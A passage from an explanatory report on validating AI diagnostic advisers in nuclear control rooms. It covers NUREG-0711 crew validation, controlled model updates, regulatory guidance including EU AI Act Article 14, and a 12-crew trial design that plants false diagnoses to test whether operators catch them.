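Park and colleagues trained students for about three hours and operators for about two. Such short training favours familiar tools, because a new tool that is awkward at first might be quick to use after a month. In a later Rancor experiment, 16 nuclear engineering students completed four rounds of scenarios, and their accuracy rose to about the level of the operators in the earlier study. Practice on the simulator can therefore close part of the gap between students and operators, at least on Rancor's simple plant.

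Other changes work against the tool. After months of good advice, operators may stop checking it and lose the skills that Bainbridge worried about, which a one-day trial cannot show. Such a trial probably makes usability look worse than it would be after a year of use and error-catching look better, and no correction factor can adjust for the difference.

US plants can measure the change during the regular requalification training that licensed operators already do in the simulator. A plant could include one scenario with a false diagnosis before the tool goes live and another, with a different fault, every six months afterward. If the share of crews that catch the error fell from ten in twelve to six in twelve, the plant would have found a decline that an acceptance test could not reveal.

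### Integrated system validation

A new control-room design goes through a final test called integrated system validation, in which real crews run a realistic simulator with the finished displays, procedures and staffing. NRC reviewers judge how an applicant does this against NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (Revision 3, 2012), which is guidance for reviewing the design process.

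The team first samples operating conditions. NUREG-0711 calls for a range of plant conditions (normal operation, failed instruments and displays, transients and accidents), a range of tasks (including those that matter most to safety and those that procedures do not cover well), and circumstances known to make work harder, such as high workload or fatigue. It warns against favouring scenarios that are easy to run, familiar, or certain to end well. A false AI diagnosis fits among the failed instruments and displays.

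The simulator has to represent the complete control room with high fidelity. The participants should be the same kind of operators who work at the plant, at the staffing levels the plant will use, including the minimum. They should not be the engineers who designed the system or a hand-picked crew of the best operators. They train on the new design first, so that the test measures the design and not their first reactions to it.

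The team then chooses its measures and sets the criteria before anyone runs a scenario. It uses pass/fail measures to decide whether the design is acceptable. These usually concern the plant and the actions that protect it. For example, the crew must isolate a leaking steam generator within the time assumed in the safety analysis. Diagnostic measures, such as workload, situation awareness and the sequence of displays opened, help the team understand why a crew struggled. "Diagnostic" here does not refer to diagnosing the plant. A high workload score would not normally fail a design by itself.

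After a pilot run, several crews work through the scenarios in a varied order, and the test staff avoid helping them. The team looks for problems that recur across crews and compares different measures of the same thing. Because real performance will vary more than it does in a handful of runs, the results should meet the criteria with some margin. A crew that takes nine minutes and fifty seconds to finish an action with a ten-minute limit meets the criterion, but with almost no margin.

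Anything that falls short becomes a "human engineering discrepancy", which the team records, investigates and ranks by its effect on safety. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant has to resolve the cause before the design counts as validated. Discrepancies with safety consequences need a correction, and the team has to check that it works and has not caused a new problem. The applicant can justify leaving minor discrepancies uncorrected, although several together may add up to a serious one.

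Validation is a demanding test of whether the crew and the control room together meet the requirements, but it does not need a comparison group without the tool. Twelve good crews could ignore the AI panel completely and still pass every scenario, and the design would pass too. A plant that wants to know whether the tool helps still has to run an experiment comparing performance with and without it.

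### When the model can change

A validation result applies to the version of the model that the crews used. Engineers can retrain a model overnight, whereas a pump or a display stays much the same after it passes validation. A higher accuracy score for the retrained model does not show that the earlier validation result still holds.

An update can make a tool more accurate but leave operators' trust in it less well calibrated. Suppose version 1 names the right fault in 95 of 100 test cases, and version 2 in 97. Version 2 may have fixed all five of version 1's mistakes and made three new ones, in cases that version 1 always got right. Operators who learned to doubt the tool during alarm floods will now doubt it when it is correct, and trust it on the three faults where it has become unreliable.

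Bye argues that designers should first decide who will use a system's output and for what, then derive the validation tests from that, whatever technology the system uses. He also suggests confinement, which strictly limits what a model can take in and affect. His example is a trained agent that controls the level in a tank at a chemical plant. In a nuclear plant, engineers could test such an agent over its limited range, and ordinary safety systems would deal with the consequences if it failed.

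Confinement is less effective for a tool that advises people. The software may be unable to move a valve, but a supervisor who believes it can order anything. A safe procedure for updates would therefore have to consider the crew as well as the model:

- The plant runs a frozen version and records its number with every diagnosis. It does not use a model that a supplier can change remotely.
- Each new version goes through the same library of recorded and simulated cases, and engineers list every case in which the answer changed, including those in which the total score improved.
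- If answers change for faults that matter to safety, crews train on the changes and repeat the wrong-advice scenarios.
- If the update adds faults to the list or changes what the screen shows, the plant treats it as a new design and validates it again with crews.

The plant can also change while the model stays the same. A replacement pump or a recalibrated gauge may produce readings unlike the training data, so the library of cases needs to expand as the plant changes. NUREG-0711 already calls for monitoring human performance after a design goes into service, and a plant can add these checks to that monitoring.

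### What nuclear regulators have said

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles but creates no new requirements. They suggest considering how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much autonomy it has. They regard existing safety engineering and standards as the starting point, and also discuss human factors, the design of the system around the AI, and management of the model throughout its life.

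A diagnostic tool is hard to place on those two measures. It has little autonomy, because a person decides and acts, but a crew that accepts every diagnosis gives it more autonomy than its design documents specify. The same difficulty arises with the NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI, which distinguishes AI that assists a person's decision, AI that augments it, AI that decides under supervision, and AI that decides alone. Placing an untested tool on such a scale means assuming how operators will behave, and a trial that includes false diagnoses can check that assumption.

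Regulators have since moved from stating principles to running exercises. Bye mentions RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. It is a "sandbox" in which regulators and industry work through a proposed use of AI together before anyone applies for permission. RegLab produced its first final report in 2026. Bye also describes how quickly attitudes have changed. A few years ago the industry would hardly discuss AI, but in March 2026 the NRC's annual conference included a session on human-AI work. None of this is an approved method for validating an AI adviser in a control room. For now, an applicant would have to build its case from general guidance such as NUREG-0711.

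In the United States, a utility that adds an advisory panel to an existing control room would also have to determine whether the change needs the NRC's prior approval, because plants can make some changes on their own after a documented evaluation. If the change doesn't need approval, an outside reviewer might never see the crew trials.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

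These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

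Whether Article 14 covers a diagnostic tool depends on the plant and how the tool is used. The Act's list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool that helps a nuclear crew choose an emergency procedure could well count, since its failure could endanger people. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, and a supplier might argue that the tool only prepares a decision that operators make. That argument seems weak for a panel that names the fault and the procedure number during a disturbance, but stronger for a search tool that finds old incident reports.

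Chemical plants are not on the list, so the same software on the methanol tank might fall outside the high-risk rules unless it were a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment. Operators need the same protection in both plants, so a company that runs both would be sensible to use the same test.

Article 14 does not say how to show that oversight is effective. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" A button for rejecting the diagnosis satisfies Article 14's wording about disregarding the output, but an operator who cannot tell when to press it provides little oversight. The closest thing to direct evidence of effective oversight is the share of false diagnoses that crews reject, provided they also accept most correct ones.

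### A study plan with 12 crews

Suppose a utility wants to test a classifier that was wrong in 5% of its offline tests. It can borrow 12 licensed crews of four people for two days each, or 96 person-days excluding instructors. A reasonable plan gives each crew eight main scenarios, four with the tool and four without.

No crew should see the same fault twice, so the team writes two sets of four scenarios, X and Y, of similar difficulty. It then balances both the order and the sets:

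| Crews | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Set X with the tool | Set Y without it |
| 4 to 6 | Set Y with the tool | Set X without it |
| 7 to 9 | Set X without the tool | Set Y with it |
| 10 to 12 | Set Y without the tool | Set X with it |

Half the crews start with the tool, and each scenario gets six runs with it and six without. Practice and tiredness therefore affect both conditions about equally, and an unusually easy scenario cannot favour either condition.

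The team has to plant wrong main diagnoses because the classifier would make too few on its own. The plan produces 48 runs with the tool. At a 5% error rate, the team could expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 wrong main diagnoses, with a chance of about 9% (0.95 to the power of 48) of seeing none. Getting 12 by chance would take about 240 runs, or 20 for each crew.

Each crew gets one false main diagnosis, in its second, third or fourth run with the tool. To keep the errors realistic, the team replays mistakes the classifier made in the offline tests. It should prefer mistakes that would lead to the wrong procedure and that the crew could detect from the instruments. Each set includes two scenarios for this purpose. Some crews get the false diagnosis in one and the correct diagnosis in the other, and the remaining crews get the reverse, so the team can compare right and wrong advice on the same fault.

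Before the first run, crews spend half a day with the tool, and the instructor truthfully tells them that its advice will sometimes be wrong. The pass/fail measures, set in advance, are whether the crew enters the right procedure in time and whether it keeps the plant within its limits. Workload, awareness and the displays the crew opens are used to explain the results. Crews answer the same awareness questions in both conditions.

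The trial compares each crew with itself, which removes much of the difference between fast and slow crews. With 12 crews, it has an 80% chance of detecting an average time difference of about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. If that standard deviation is 60 seconds, the trial will usually detect an average time saving of 55 seconds but will often miss one of 30.

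**What they can show about safety.** Suppose every crew rejects its false diagnosis. Twelve successes in twelve sound conclusive, but if the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹². Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

so a perfect result still allows a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. To bring the limit down to 5%, the utility would need 59 crews without a failure. Giving each crew a second false diagnosis would appear to halve the limit, but a crew that has just caught one error is looking for the next.

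Suppose instead that three of the 12 crews follow the false diagnosis into the wrong procedure. On the same faults, crews choose the wrong procedure in two of 24 runs without the tool and in none with correct advice. The difference between 25% and 8% could easily be chance, but three crews in the wrong procedure are still a validation failure whatever the p-value, and the team has to find out why. If none of the three opened the supply-line trend, the obvious remedy is to show that trend beside the diagnosis and repeat the scenario with new crews.

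The tool might still be an improvement for the plant as a whole. If it is wrong 5% of the time and crews then enter the wrong procedure 25% of the time, this happens in 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25% of disturbances, compared with 8% without the tool. On these figures, the tool would do more harm than good only if it were wrong more than about a third of the time.

That calculation is uncertain because two failures in 24 runs are compatible with a true unaided failure rate anywhere from 1% to 27%. If licensed crews choose the wrong procedure only 1% of the time, the tool does net harm once it is wrong in more than 4% of cases, and this one is wrong in 5%. The 5% figure comes from simulated data. A study of twelve crews can show how people fail with a tool and whether it saves a lot of time, but not whether it makes a plant safer overall.

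### The objection to planted errors

Some researchers and operators will object that planting errors changes the trust that the trial is supposed to measure. In the plan above, one main diagnosis in four is false, so the tool appears to be wrong five times as often as it really is. Crews would learn to doubt it, so they would check it more and catch more errors than they would in the plant.

The team can remove most of this effect by adding minor disturbances, such as a drifting sensor, to each run. If there are four per run and the tool diagnoses them all correctly, a crew sees 20 diagnoses and one error, which is the 5% rate from the offline tests. The same disturbances have to appear in the runs without the tool, or the workload scores will not be comparable. Each crew sees only one false main diagnosis, so no earlier error puts it on guard.

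Crews will remain somewhat suspicious because they know they are in a trial. This is also true of every simulator session, and instructors routinely stage pump and gauge failures there without complaints that this undermines trust in the equipment. The remaining bias mostly makes crews more vigilant than they would be in the plant. If alert crews who have been warned that the tool can be wrong still follow a false diagnosis, crews on a quiet night shift are unlikely to do better. But catching every error when they expect trouble does not show that operators would catch them in the plant.

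Operators who see deliberate errors in a trial may also distrust the tool when they return to the control room. A debriefing that shows which advice was false, and which readings contradicted it, can teach them the tool's weak points. The team can test this by asking operators before and after the trial how often they expect the tool to be right about each kind of fault. If their estimates move towards the accuracy measured offline, the deliberate errors have improved calibration. If their estimates drop for every fault, including those the tool always gets right, the trial has made them too distrustful, and the plant should retrain them before it switches the tool on.
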